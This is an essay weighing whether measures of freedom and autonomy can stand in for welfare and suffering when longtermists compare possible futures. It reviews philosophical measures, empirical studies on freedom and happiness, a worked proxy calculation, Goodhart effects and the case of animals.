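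Most people seem to judge freedom by counting options. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) described two men who needed minor surgery to 4,902 people in ten countries. The men's insurance plans covered different hospitals, each with one score for its staff and another for its comfort. In 15 comparisons, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better all things considered. A large majority answered the question about freedom as if they were counting hospitals. When they judged the plans overall, people varied a good deal, but the most common rules took account of the hospitals' quality. Freedom still mattered, since participants preferred the plan with more freedom 48 per cent of the time when it had no better hospital to offer.

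Counting options may be a fair account of what people mean by "more freedom" even if it isn't how they decide which situation is better. A longtermist who ranks futures is asking something closer to which plan is better than which plan offers more freedom. The survey was also an easy test of counting, because no plan had more than three hospitals and the choice could not affect the patient's overall health. Respondents never had to compare many trivial options with fewer important ones, such as ten thousand wallpapers with a hundred ways of life.

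### Carter's physical measure

Counting options requires deciding where one option ends and the next begins. Schmidt points out that two wine cellars give a person more freedom than two bottles of wine, although each pair contains two things. He leaves open how to divide up options and assumes that some consistent way exists.

Ian Carter has tried to supply one. He starts from a formula by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, in which a person's freedom equals

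F / (F + U),

where F is the number of acts that nobody prevents her from doing and U is the number that somebody does prevent. If she can do 60 acts and other people prevent another 40, she scores 0.6.

Cote explains the difficulties Carter faces in counting acts. A driver who stretches her arm out of the window to signal a turn has moved her arm, put it outside the car and signalled. If these are three acts, there may be no end to the number she has performed, since we can always add another description. Carter follows the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that in such a case there is only one act, a bodily movement that people can describe in many ways.

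Suppose your clap would start an avalanche and mine would only make a noise. We can make the same movement, but you seem able to do more. Carter therefore gives more weight to movements whose foreseeable effects would take up more space and time. If two movements would have the same effects, such as firing a gun at the same target with either hand, he counts those effects once. He also divides space and time into small cells so that the number of possible movements is finite.

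Carter's measure doesn't require anyone to judge whether an option is good. He wants this because he thinks freedom has non-specific value, which would be left out if only options we already approve of counted. He also expects varied options to score well without a separate adjustment for variety, because the effects of very different acts overlap less.

However, physical size is a poor guide to variety and a worse one to importance. The power to start an avalanche may well add more to a woman's score than the power to leave her husband. Steiner's ratio is also poorly suited to comparing distant periods, because it gives a castaway whom nobody prevents from doing anything the maximum score of 1, however little there is to do on the island. On Schmidt's Ability View, which suits such comparisons better, the castaway has very little freedom.

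Carter does not expect anybody to measure these volumes. He suggests estimating a person's freedom by multiplying the market value of her possessions and skills by a score for how much of various types of freedom she has. Cote objects that this score already includes the freedom to do things with one's money, so Carter counts it twice, and that Carter gives no good reason for multiplying the two scores instead of, say, adding them. The method also poses a problem for longtermists who track freedom because welfare is hard to estimate. If they then track wealth because freedom is hard to measure, they are using wealth as a proxy for freedom, which is itself a proxy for welfare.

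### Weighing the quality of options

Economists ordinarily value a menu by its best option, so adding a worse option, such as being beheaded, doesn't change the menu's value. Foster illustrates the problem with using this rule to measure freedom through the example of Jill, a new graduate who most wants to be a civil engineer. The rule gives her the same score whether engineering is the only career open to her or she chooses it from dozens of good careers. Likewise, the managed future would score the same as the open one if the administration picked people's favourite lives for them.

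One fix is to consider both the quality and the number of options. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) surveys rules that do this. Some compare the best options first and count options only to break ties. A more cautious rule ranks one set of options above another only when it is better on both quality and number, and otherwise leaves the two unranked.

Amartya Sen and others instead allow for the possibility that Jill doesn't yet know what she wants. In Foster's version, menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if, for every preference she might reasonably turn out to have, the best option on A is at least as good as the best option on B. Adding teaching to Jill's menu increases her freedom if she might come to prefer it to engineering, but adding beheading doesn't, because she couldn't reasonably come to prefer it. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, assigned probabilities to the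 possible preferences and averaged the value of the best option across them, much as in the formula for the woman choosing between city and farm.

Somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and the ranking of menus depends on that decision. Foster shows that counting certain options turns his comparison into a complete ranking. If we allow only one preference, this ranking is the same as judging menus by their best option. If we allow every conceivable preference, including a preference for being beheaded, it is the same as counting all the options on each menu.

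Plausible principles about the quality of options can also conflict. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) derives a paradox from five conditions that he thinks should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. One condition concerns adding an option that any rational person would like less than those already available.

### Counting kinds of option

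Perhaps we could set aside the quality of the options and measure how varied they are. Klemisch-Ahlert suggested in 1993 that we treat options as points in a space and measure the range they span. A new option then adds range only if it lies outside the shape that encloses the others. This handles the wallpaper example, but if range is all that matters, someone who can work either 0 or 60 hours a week gains no freedom from also being able to work 30.

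In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu proposed sorting each set of options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, then ranking the sets by the smallest number of groups needed. Barley and oats would form one group, while medicine and oats would need two, so the second set would rank as offering more freedom, as most people think it should.

It is tempting to go further and measure how different each option is from the rest. A natural rule would be that, of two options we might add to a menu, the one less like its nearest neighbour there adds more freedom. Cote reports a proof by Martin van Hees that no consistent ranking can follow this rule once there are four or more options. Suppose the options are houses at miles 0, 1, 3 and 4 along a road, and distance stands for difference:

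- {0, 1, 4} beats {0, 1, 3}. Starting from houses 0 and 1, house 4 is three miles from its nearest neighbour and house 3 is only two.
- {0, 1, 4} ties with {1, 3, 4}. Starting from houses 1 and 4, houses 0 and 3 are each one mile from their nearest neighbour.
- {1, 3, 4} ties with {0, 1, 3}. Starting from houses 1 and 3, houses 4 and 0 are each one mile from their nearest neighbour.

The two ties imply that {0, 1, 4} ties with {0, 1, 3}, but {0, 1, 4} also ranks higher. Any consistent measure of diversity must therefore violate a rule that seems obviously right.

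Even a consistent measure of freedom would need someone to decide which differences between options matter. A designer can tell thousands of wallpapers apart. But we say that becoming a doctor and growing oats differ more than striped and floral wallpaper do, because careers have much more effect on how people's lives go.

### Values in, or values out

Someone who judges futures by freedom can count options or measure volumes without any view about what is good for people, but she may then have to rank the wallpaper future first. Her rankings become more sensible if she gives weight to quality or to important differences. To do that, though, she has to judge what will make future people's lives go well, and the proposal was meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

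Putting values into the measure also weakens the evidence for using freedom as a proxy. If a researcher gives more weight to options that tend to make people happy, and then finds that freer people are happier, she has partly built that result into her measure. The same finding would be much stronger evidence that freedom brings happiness if she had simply counted the options.

A defender can reply that judging an option roughly takes much less knowledge than forecasting how people will feel. We can leave beheading out of the count knowing only that almost nobody will want it. We can rank a career in medicine above a new wallpaper without predicting how much any doctor will enjoy her work, or for how long. Rough judgments of worth also depend mostly on predicting whether something will feel good or bad, which is the part of affective forecasting that people do well.

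This reply partly works. If the open future contained every life available in the managed one, plus others that people might reasonably want, it would offer more freedom by Foster's test, and nobody would have to forecast any feelings. But real futures will seldom be related this way. Suppose people in one future can live in a city or on a farm, and people in another can live in a city or at sea. If some might reasonably prefer farms and others the sea, Foster's test does not rank the two futures. To rank them, we would have to estimate how many people will have each preference and how much it will matter to them, which means forecasting welfare again. Rough judgments can therefore remove absurd results at the bottom of the scale and settle the easy comparisons, but they leave open most of the hard ones, where a longtermist most wanted a proxy.

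### Vital capability density

WillPearson's measure covers dependence on other people as well as options. He calls the physical space that an activity requires its capability footprint. Navigating by satellite has a footprint that reaches into orbit, and it depends on other people, who could stop maintaining the satellites. Navigating by compass has a footprint that reaches the Earth's molten core, but it is still autonomous because nobody can switch the core off. He counts any activity that involves other people as dependent on them. This includes buying in a competitive market, where another seller will step in if one withdraws, because monopolies, regulation and hard times can still cut people off.

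He then takes a person's vital activities, the ones that keep her alive and give her life meaning. He combines the footprints of all those that depend on other agents, counting any overlap once, and divides the number of vital activities by the resulting volume:

vital capability density = number of vital activities / volume that depends on other agents.

In a hypothetical example, a woman in a modern town with 40 vital activities and a dependent footprint of 2,000 units scores 40/2,000 = 0.02. A woman on a remote smallholding with 10 activities and a dependent footprint of 100 units scores 0.10. By this measure, the second woman is five times as autonomous, although she has a quarter of the activities. If she stopped depending on anyone, her footprint would be zero and her score would be undefined. The same would be true of a hermit with three activities and a self-sufficient colonist with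 three thousand.

WillPearson partly answers this by saying that the aim is to shrink people's footprints while keeping or increasing the number of things they can do, so moving from the town to the smallholding would not count as progress. But with that condition we can recognise progress without the ratio, and we still can't compare two lives when one has more activities and the other has less dependence.

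Adding a constant to the footprint would prevent division by zero, but the ranking would then depend on the constant. If it is 100, the smallholder still scores higher, with 10/200 = 0.05 against 40/2,100, or about 0.019. With any constant above about 533, the woman in the town scores higher. We can't work out which constant to use from the idea of autonomy. We also still have the problem of telling options apart, since her score rises if we list "cooking" as ten separate recipes. And the measure depends on values, because someone has to decide which activities give a life meaning.

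Volume also measures dependence badly. A landlord who could evict his tenant tomorrow takes up far less space than a power grid that has not failed in years. Cote's work suggests a better way to measure what worries WillPearson. Some philosophers hold that a person is unfree if someone could arbitrarily stop her, even if nobody is doing so now. Cote turns this idea into a measure by asking how much the world would have to change before she lost an option. If a bad mood is enough for the landlord to evict his tenant, her home adds little to her freedom.

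### Empowerment

Researchers who study animals and artificial agents have their own measure, called "empowerment", which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes because they like to be prepared, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't worked out how their lives would differ with one.

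Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. The definition borrows the idea of channel capacity, which is the most information that a sender can reliably get to a receiver through a channel that may be noisy. Here the agent's actions are what it sends, and the later state of its sensors is what it receives. If A is a sequence of actions and S is the later sensor state, then

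empowerment = max I(A; S),

where I(A; S) is the amount of information, in bits, that S carries about A. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions.

When the effect of each action is certain, empowerment can be calculated by counting states. An agent that can reach n later states and tell them apart has an empowerment of log₂ n bits. Eight reachable states give 3 bits, two give 1 bit, and an agent that ends up in the same state whatever it does has 0 bits. Each doubling of the number of states adds one bit, so going from one state to two adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Extra actions that lead to the same state add nothing, so we don't need to decide how many acts a driver performs when she signals a turn.

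The full definition is useful when effects are uncertain. Suppose a prisoner has two buttons, and each turns on one of eight lights at random. Eight outcomes are possible, but his choice of button doesn't affect which one occurs, so his empowerment is zero. This improves on counting outcomes, since outcomes a person cannot influence are not options. The definition also requires that the agent be able to perceive the effect, which suits the study of behaviour better than ethics. A woman who can save a stranger's life by posting a cheque seems free to do so even if she will never learn the result.

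Salge and colleagues describe the measure as universal and independent of any task. In principle, it can apply to money in a bank account, social rank among chimpanzees or the sugar around a bacterium. They also call it local, meaning that an agent can calculate it from what happens in its own surroundings. That is less useful to a longtermist, who would need to know the surroundings of someone in the year 3000. She would also have to choose how many steps ahead to look and how finely to divide what the person senses, and these choices can change the score.

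Empowerment's inventors intended it as a proxy, reasoning that an agent with more influence is better prepared, and that better prepared organisms tend to survive and reproduce. Salge and colleagues say research has not yet settled whether organisms behave as if they maximise it. Even if they do, that would link empowerment to survival, not happiness. The score also doesn't depend on how good or bad the available states are. A prisoner who can choose among eight equally miserable cells has 3 bits of empowerment, while someone who can only choose between staying in prison and going home has 1.

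### Reasoning and manipulation

All these measures deal mainly with one of Raz's three conditions for autonomy, the range of options. They largely or entirely leave out whether a person can reason about her ends and whether other people coerce or manipulate her. The bacterium has some empowerment, because its movements affect how much sugar it will sense, but it doesn't direct its life by thinking about what it wants. A delirious patient who can walk into any room in a hospital could have the same menu of options as a doctor who works there.

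We can close part of this gap by being stricter about what people are able to do. Cote argues that options can be more or less accessible, and that weakness of will can make them less so. A smoker who keeps failing to stop would then get only partial credit for the option of stopping. Similarly, we could give the delirious patient little credit for options she cannot understand. But even when all of a person's options are fully accessible, someone else may be making the decisions.

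Foster's example of Jill shows how counting options can miss a loss of freedom. Suppose Jill becomes a teacher because her society thinks engineering unsuitable for women and removes it from the careers she may choose. She has fewer options, so a count would show the loss. Now suppose all the careers remain open, but a village chief pressures her until she wants what he wants, and she becomes a teacher. Or suppose an official looks through the full list and picks teaching for her. In both cases the list is as long as before, so a measure based on it alone would show no loss. These last two losses concern what Sen calls the process aspect of freedom, which is about how a choice comes about, rather than the opportunity aspect, which is about what people can achieve.

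The administration of the managed future could exploit any measure of freedom based on options alone. It could give its citizens the same options as people in the open future while continuing to shape what they want, and the two futures would score the same.

Surveys that ask people how they make decisions, as the British survey on autonomy does, may fail to detect manipulation because it works best when its victims don't notice it. A manipulated person might sincerely answer that she makes up her own mind.

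## Do people with more freedom suffer less?

Researchers study how freedom relates to well-being without a perfect measure of freedom. Some rate countries' laws, some ask people how free they feel, and a few give people more choices and observe the effects. Whether freedom can stand in for an estimate of suffering depends on what they find.

### Comparing countries

Veenhoven (2000), in *Freedom and Happiness*, compared 46 nations in the early 1990s. He measured people's opportunity to choose by free trade, political rights and freedom in private matters such as religion, travel and marriage. He measured their capability to choose by schooling, individualist attitudes to work and how far people felt in control of their fate. He measured happiness by national averages on a scale from 1 to 4. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* lists about 60,000 respondents for the study.

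Freer nations were happier. The combined freedom score had a correlation of 0.64 with average happiness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But freer nations were also richer, and when Veenhoven adjusted for wealth, the correlation fell to 0.26 and was no longer statistically significant. The sample had only 46 nations, so by a rough calculation the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.5. Veenhoven adds that the adjustment may go too far, because if freedom makes a country rich and wealth makes its people happy, adjusting for wealth removes a real benefit of freedom.

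Economic freedom had the strongest correlation, at 0.69, or 0.43 after the adjustment. The correlation for political freedom was 0.39, which fell to an insignificant 0.16. The result for economic freedom is less secure than these figures suggest, because Gropper, Lawson and Thorne (2011) describe more recent work on it as mixed.

Veenhoven also found that freedom correlated with happiness in rich nations (0.49) but not in poor ones (0.07). With about two dozen nations in each group, a difference that large would turn up by chance roughly one time in seven. The contrast was bigger when he divided nations by their citizens' capability to choose. Political freedom had a correlation of 0.76 with happiness where capability was high and −0.30 where it was low. He had expected something like this, since opportunities don't help people who can't take them. Another possible explanation is that around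 half of the low-capability nations had just left communism, so their citizens had new political rights but were miserable because of the upheaval.

Following countries for longer is one way around such accidents of timing. Fischer and Boer (2011), in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*, report that Inglehart and colleagues (2008) found happiness rising in 45 of the 52 countries with long enough records. The rise came alongside economic growth, democracy and social tolerance. Inglehart's team argued that these changes gave people a sense of free choice, which made them happier. But the changes tended to happen together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to freedom.

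More recent evidence is mixed. *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) compares happiness in 136 countries between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, and finds that it rose significantly in 79 and fell significantly in 41. Among Western industrial countries, which are mostly very free, 15 became less happy and only four became happier. Freedom evidently didn't prevent these drops, though it may have had nothing to do with them.

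### Distress, anxiety and burnout

Average happiness measures suffering only indirectly. Fischer and Boer therefore pooled published studies that had used standard questionnaires on psychological distress, anxiety and burnout, covering 420,599 people in 63 societies. They asked whether a country's wealth or its individualism better predicted its scores. They defined individualism as a culture's encouragement of people to choose their own course in life, and measured it by averaging three existing indices.

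Individualism predicted well-being more consistently than wealth did. Richer countries showed less anxiety on both measures, but wealth made no significant difference once Fischer and Boer controlled for individualism. They conclude that wealth may improve well-being only by making societies more individualist.

The effect on distress was small. Scores could range from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.17. With wealth held constant, a country about one standard deviation more individualist than another scored 0.029 lower, which is about a third of one symptom per person on the popular 12-question version. Some countries were also far from the trend. Sweden scored only 0.07, but Nigeria, at 0.11, had less distress than Britain (0.17) and the United States (0.20).

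More individualism did not always go with less distress. It went with more distress among the most traditional societies and less among European ones. At the most individualist end of the European group, however, the benefit levelled off, and more individualism went with more temporary anxiety. Fischer and Boer suggest that too much autonomy may do harm, though they put more weight on the overall trend.

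Individualism is an imperfect stand-in for autonomy because a country's values can be individualist while many of its people have few options. One of the three indices, Inglehart's, is also based partly on answers about happiness, which may explain some of its link with well-being.

### Feeling free and having options

The largest current source of data is the Gallup World Poll, which asks people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their lives. Helliwell and colleagues use 2,365 annual national averages from 155 countries to estimate how the answers relate to well-being. They adjust for income, health, generosity, corruption and social support (having someone to count on in trouble).

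Suppose that the share of people satisfied with their freedom is 20 percentage points higher in one country than in another, and that the countries are otherwise alike. On these estimates:

- People's rating of their own lives is 0.31 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- The average share who laughed, enjoyed themselves or did something interesting the day before is 7.7 percentage points higher.
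- The average share who felt worried, sad or angry is only 1.8 percentage points lower.

People who feel free seem to have more enjoyment but not much less distress. When Helliwell and colleagues also control for emotions, the link between freedom and life ratings roughly halves, and they conclude that much of the link works through positive feelings. Social support's estimated effect on negative feelings is nearly four times as large as freedom's, so someone who mainly wants to reduce misery might do better to track social support.

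When a survey asks the same people how free and how happy they feel, cheerful people may give good answers to both, which could inflate the link between the two. Helliwell and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting each country's respondents in half and using one half's answers about freedom and other social conditions to predict the other half's life ratings. The estimates shrank by less than 6 per cent. This rules out individual cheerfulness as the explanation, but not a national habit of giving cheerful answers.

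Happiness may also make people feel free. Helliwell and colleagues warn that the effects probably run both ways, because happier people are healthier, more trusting and better able to cope. Veenhoven considers whether happy citizens are more tolerant and so make free institutions possible. He doubts that this explains much, since frustration has often led people to win their freedom, as in the French Revolution.

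A more basic problem is that people can be satisfied with their freedom without having much of it. The citizens of the managed future could all tell Gallup that they were satisfied, because they had never wanted anything the administration withheld. Veenhoven's scores for opportunity had a correlation of 0.54 with how free people said they felt, so differences in opportunity account for only about 29 per cent of the differences in felt freedom. Average life ratings in the latest rankings are also nearly the same in Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy (6.817), and the United States (6.816).

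This is a problem for the proxy claim in particular, because felt freedom is a reaction to circumstances and so will be about as hard to forecast as happiness. A longtermist who wants something easier to forecast has to use people's actual options, but the evidence linking those options to well-being is weaker.

### Acting willingly

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, according to which everyone needs autonomy, competence and good relationships, and does badly when any of these is missing. Autonomy here means doing things because you endorse them. A woman who looks after her elderly father because she believes she should is acting autonomously, even if her culture expects it and she never considered anything else.

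In *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003) asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various cultural practices, some individualist and some collectivist. In all four countries, people who followed them for their own reasons reported greater well-being than those who did so under pressure. If that is right, a traditional society can meet its members' need for autonomy, provided they really accept its customs.

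These are still correlations, but there are also trials. Ntoumanis and colleagues (2021) pooled 73 studies of health programmes based on the theory, each with a comparison group. A doctor or trainer in these programmes might offer patients choices and explain the reasons for advice instead of giving orders. By the end, people in the programmes had slightly better physical and psychological health than the comparison groups. The programmes usually also tried to make people feel more competent and better supported, so we can't credit all the improvement to autonomy.

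This research concerns how people come to act as they do, so it supports Raz's conception of autonomy more than it supports counting options. But it doesn't help longtermists much with forecasting, because they would have to know whether people in the year 3000 will endorse their own lives.

### The nursing home

In the best-known experiment on giving people control, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home (*The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged*, 1976). The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives there. They could arrange their rooms as they liked, choose which night to watch a film, and pick a plant to look after. He stressed to residents on the other floor that the staff were responsible for them. They also got plants and a film, but nurses watered the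 plants and the staff chose the night.

Three weeks later, 93 per cent of the first group had improved overall, compared with 21 per cent of the second, according to their own answers and those of nurses and interviewers. The first group were happier, more alert and more active. At an 18-month follow-up, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second.

The difference in deaths made the study famous, but it is weak evidence. If the treatment had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Rodin and Langer first reported a much more decisive result, then published a correction. The experimenters also assigned whole floors rather than individuals, so other differences between the floors could have affected the outcome. And the first group got encouragement and something to care for along with their choices, so any benefit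 may not have come from choice alone.

Even so, the study has one great advantage over comparisons between countries: the researchers changed people's situation themselves. The result makes it plausible that a little more control helps people who have very little, but it isn't evidence about what happens when people who already have a great deal of control get more.

### Too many jams

Some psychologists think that people who already have plenty of options can be worse off with more. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a California food shop for their paper *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). More shoppers stopped when the table held 24 jams than when it held six, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent of those who stopped at the small one. In another experiment, students who picked a chocolate from six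 enjoyed it more than students who picked from 30.

Fischer and Boer summarise the usual explanation. Having no choice is bad, and the first few options help people get what they want. As options multiply, people have more to compare and more attractive things to give up, and they blame themselves if the result disappoints them.

Later work has mostly made the effect look smaller. Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, though results varied widely between experiments. To explain this variation, Chernev and colleagues (2015) analyzed 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that larger selections cause trouble under particular conditions, such as when the options are complicated, the decision is difficult or people are unsure what they like.

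The last condition, uncertainty about one's own tastes, is awkward for defenders of freedom because it was the main reason for keeping many options, yet it also makes choosing among them hard. Many options can still help people who are unsure of their tastes if they have time to try them. The woman choosing between city and farm can try both, but she might still panic if she had to pick one of 30 towns within a few days.

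Schmidt rejects the broader "paradox of choice", the claim that too much choice makes people worse off overall. He argues that freedom is useful to individuals and societies in so many ways that anyone making this claim needs very strong evidence. In his view, the experiments behind it are weak, often fail to replicate, and can't be generalized to other kinds of choice, let alone to whole lives. He adds that broad social trends suggest the opposite.

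Schmidt is right that studies of choosing jam tell us little about freedom of religion, and leaving a shop without jam is a minor hardship. But a longtermist who uses freedom as a proxy needs evidence that more freedom helps, not just a lack of good evidence that it harms. Schmidt says that some evidence "strongly" suggests a link between freedom and well-being even after allowing for other factors, and cites Veenhoven among others. Veenhoven's figures support this for economic freedom but not for political, private or overall freedom. Schmidt does say that he isn't offering a conclusive empirical case.

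### Averages and agony

Almost all of this research concerns how ordinary people feel on average, but many longtermists worry most about extreme suffering. A country's average can easily rise while its worst-off people gain nothing. Imagine 950 people who rate their lives at 7 and 50 in constant pain who rate theirs at 1, for an average of 6.7. If new freedoms raise the 950 to 7.3 and the 50 fall to 0, the average rises to about 6.9.

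The people who suffer most are also largely missing from the data. Fischer and Boer excluded clinical samples, such as people in treatment for psychological problems. The distress questionnaire they used can miss long-lasting misery because it asks people to compare their recent state with how they usually feel. With the scoring they chose, someone who has slept badly for ten years and answers "same as usual" counts as having no problem.

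The closest to an exception is a 2002 study that Fischer and Boer describe. Van Hemert and colleagues found more symptoms of depression in countries that were poorer, more collectivist and less stable as democracies. This fits the view that people with more freedom suffer less, but the study also concerned the general population, and it can't separate the effects of freedom from those of wealth.

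Severe suffering is common among free people. According to the National Center for Health Statistics, 24 per cent of adults in the United States had chronic pain in 2023, and 8.5 per cent had pain that often limited their life or work. Depression is also widespread there. More options help these people only if one of them relieves their suffering. A man with untreatable nerve pain may be able to vote, travel and change careers and still be in agony.

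A defender who holds the Ability View could reply that this man is not very free, since he cannot stop his pain and it keeps him from doing many other things. That is reasonable, but a forecaster who counts pain as a lack of freedom has to estimate how much pain there will be before she can say how free people will be.

Freedom probably prevents some of the worst suffering that people inflict on each other. Someone who can leave a violent husband or a brutal employer has a defence that a slave lacks. Surveys provide little evidence of this, since they rarely reach people who cannot leave. The case that freedom reduces severe suffering therefore depends less on survey correlations than on our understanding of how captors treat captives.

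### How strong a link does a proxy need?

A proxy only has to be better than the estimate it would replace, and an estimate of suffering centuries from now will be very poor. A simple calculation, using figures assumed for illustration, shows what it would take for a proxy to meet that standard.

A longtermist must choose between two futures. Their levels of welfare are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. She can't see welfare, but she has a signal for each future whose correlation with welfare is r, and she picks the future with the better signal. The better of two random draws from a bell curve is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If her signal were perfect, that would be her gain over tossing a coin. With an imperfect signal, her average gain is

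0.56 × r standard deviations of welfare.

Her first candidate is a direct estimate of welfare, including suffering. Suppose its typical error is three times the true spread between futures. If the true spread is 1, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, so its correlation with the truth is 1/3.16, or about 0.32.

Her other candidate is a forecast of autonomy. Suppose autonomy has a correlation of 0.5 with welfare, between the 0.64 and 0.26 that Veenhoven found for happiness before and after allowing for wealth. She can't observe future autonomy either, so suppose her forecast has a correlation of 0.8 with the autonomy people will actually have. If her forecasting errors are unrelated to welfare, the forecast's correlation with welfare is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

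She could also use both the direct estimate and autonomy. When two signals have unrelated errors, their values of r²/(1 − r²) add up. These are about 0.11 for the direct estimate and 0.19 for autonomy, and their sum of 0.30 corresponds to an r of about 0.48.

| What she uses | r | Average gain over chance | Chance of picking the better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Direct estimate | 0.32 | 0.18 | 60% |
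| Autonomy forecast | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.27 | 66% |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 0.56 | 100% |

On these assumptions, autonomy is the better single guide, as its defenders hope. But using both is better than using either alone, so the calculation gives her a reason to add autonomy to her estimate and no reason to discard the estimate. She might object that the estimate takes a lot of work and that she would lose only about 0.05 standard deviations by dropping it. That could be a good enough reason to skip it for minor decisions, but almost any gain would justify some work when the decision is about the whole future of humanity.

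The bell curve may also understate the loss, because it treats extreme outcomes as very rare. If a few possible futures contain vastly more suffering than the rest, a direct estimate may be useful mainly for identifying those few, and an average over ordinary pairs of futures hides this.

The ranking of the two signals also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the link between autonomy and welfare is 0.26, autonomy's r drops to 0.21, well below the direct estimate's 0.32, though using both still gives 0.37. If the link is 0.5 but she can forecast autonomy only at 0.3, which may be optimistic for the year 3000, autonomy's r is 0.15, and adding it to the direct estimate raises r only from 0.32 to 0.34.

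Assuming that the errors are unrelated is also convenient, but someone who wrongly imagines future technology will probably misjudge both how free people are and how they feel. If the two signals in the table had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, using both would give 0.42, hardly better than using autonomy alone.

### Unfamiliar futures

All the correlations come from people in recent societies. Where they hold, it is because free people can quit bad jobs, leave bad marriages and vote out governments that let them go hungry, and because free countries tend to have more money and less corruption. The correlations may vanish in a future where freedom no longer goes along with these advantages. For example, a cheap and harmless drug for depression could relieve the citizens of a dictatorship as effectively as those of a democracy.

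Veenhoven's results show that the link between political freedom and happiness can reverse even between groups that are alike in many ways. A forecaster who learned from the high-capability nations that political freedom goes with happiness, then applied this to the low-capability ones, would have got the direction of the link wrong. Those nations existed at the same time, and people in both groups had the same kinds of bodies and needs. The differences between either group and the world of the year 3000 are much greater.

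The pattern is more likely to last if freedom lets people escape what makes them miserable than if freedom merely accompanies wealth, since future wealth may not depend on free institutions.

### What happens when someone maximises the proxy

A proxy can also fail because people start to pursue it. The economist Charles Goodhart noted in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control, and others have since found the same problem with school test scores and hospital waiting times. High test scores usually indicate a good school, but they stop being a reliable sign when teachers have to raise them and teach only what is tested.

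Selecting a future for its high score is not in itself the problem. Suppose a longtermist uses the forecast from the table to pick the future with the most autonomy out of 100. That future will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average on her forecast, and its welfare will on average be about 1 standard deviation above the mean. This is less than she might hope for from the score, but the future is still a very good choice.

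Extrapolating from known societies can mislead if the relationship between autonomy and welfare is curved. For example, suppose welfare depends on autonomy A according to the invented formula A − A²/10. If all known societies have values of A between 0 and 2, welfare rises from 0 to 1.6 over that range, and the graph looks nearly straight. A planner who extends that line will want as much autonomy as possible. But welfare peaks when A is 5, returns to 0 when A is 10, and falls to −7.5 when A is 15. Fischer and Boer found a levelling off among the most individualist societies, which is weak evidence that the real relationship may be curved too.

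A planner who uses freedom as a proxy can also sacrifice other things that matter. Helliwell and colleagues advise against treating their estimates as causal too readily, but if they are causal, a policy that made another 20 per cent of people satisfied with their freedom would lower the measure of negative feelings by 1.8 percentage points. If the same policy loosened family and neighbourhood ties, so that 6 per cent of people no longer had anyone to count on, that would raise the measure by 2.0 points. A planner who tracked only freedom would count the policy as a success, even though it slightly increased negative feelings overall.

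Finally, an official may raise the measure without giving people any of the benefits that made it worth tracking. If the measure is how free people feel, the easiest method is to persuade them that they are free. If it is a count of options, the official can add trivial ones, such as more kinds of wallpaper. An administration that answers to people who judge it by the count has a strong reason to do this, even if nobody in it means any harm.

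These failures are much easier to catch if somebody keeps asking how people feel. If a society becomes freer but more miserable, the people living in it can notice and change course. If they measured only freedom, they would record steady progress even as they became more miserable.

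## What about beings that suffer but cannot direct their lives?

Hens have no autonomy to measure, and they can't complain as people could if they became freer but more miserable. WillPearson says in his post that he isn't trying to increase animals' autonomy as he is with humans, and isn't sure what giving hens the same autonomy would look like. His approach relies on people choosing to become more autonomous, and he doesn't know how he could offer a hen that choice. He also thinks humans still have so little autonomy that helping hens as well would be an enormous job.

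Like hens, newborn babies, most other animals and people with severe cognitive impairments can be in pain but cannot reason about how to live. There could also be beings, perhaps machines, that reason well about how to live but never feel pleasure or pain. Someone who uses autonomy as a stand-in for welfare will overlook suffering in hens and babies, and will credit such machines with good lives even though nothing is good or bad for them.

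A measure of autonomy can miss the suffering of babies, even though most of them will become autonomous. Suppose a surgeon operates on a newborn without anaesthetic. The operation succeeds, and the child grows up with no memory of it and directs her life as well as anyone. Over her lifetime she has as much autonomy as she would have had with anaesthetic, so a record of her autonomy would leave out what may be the worst hour of her life.

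### Does freedom matter to animals?

Most animals lack autonomy in Raz's sense, but they can have more or fewer options. *Persons or Property* (2018) compares several conceptions of freedom and concludes that option-freedom is a plausible political value for animals, while self-ownership and freedom from domination are not.

Cochrane (2009) argues in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* that most animals have no intrinsic interest in liberty, meaning that being free doesn't in itself make their lives go better. He starts with two humans. One is Truman Burbank, the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, who is happy but doesn't know that his life is a television programme and that his wife and friends are actors. The other is a slave whose upbringing has left her wanting nothing except to serve her master, so she gets what she wants. Cochrane thinks both are badly off, because they have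 the capacity to frame, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life and other people's control stops them from using it. By the same reasoning, the citizens of the managed future are badly off too.

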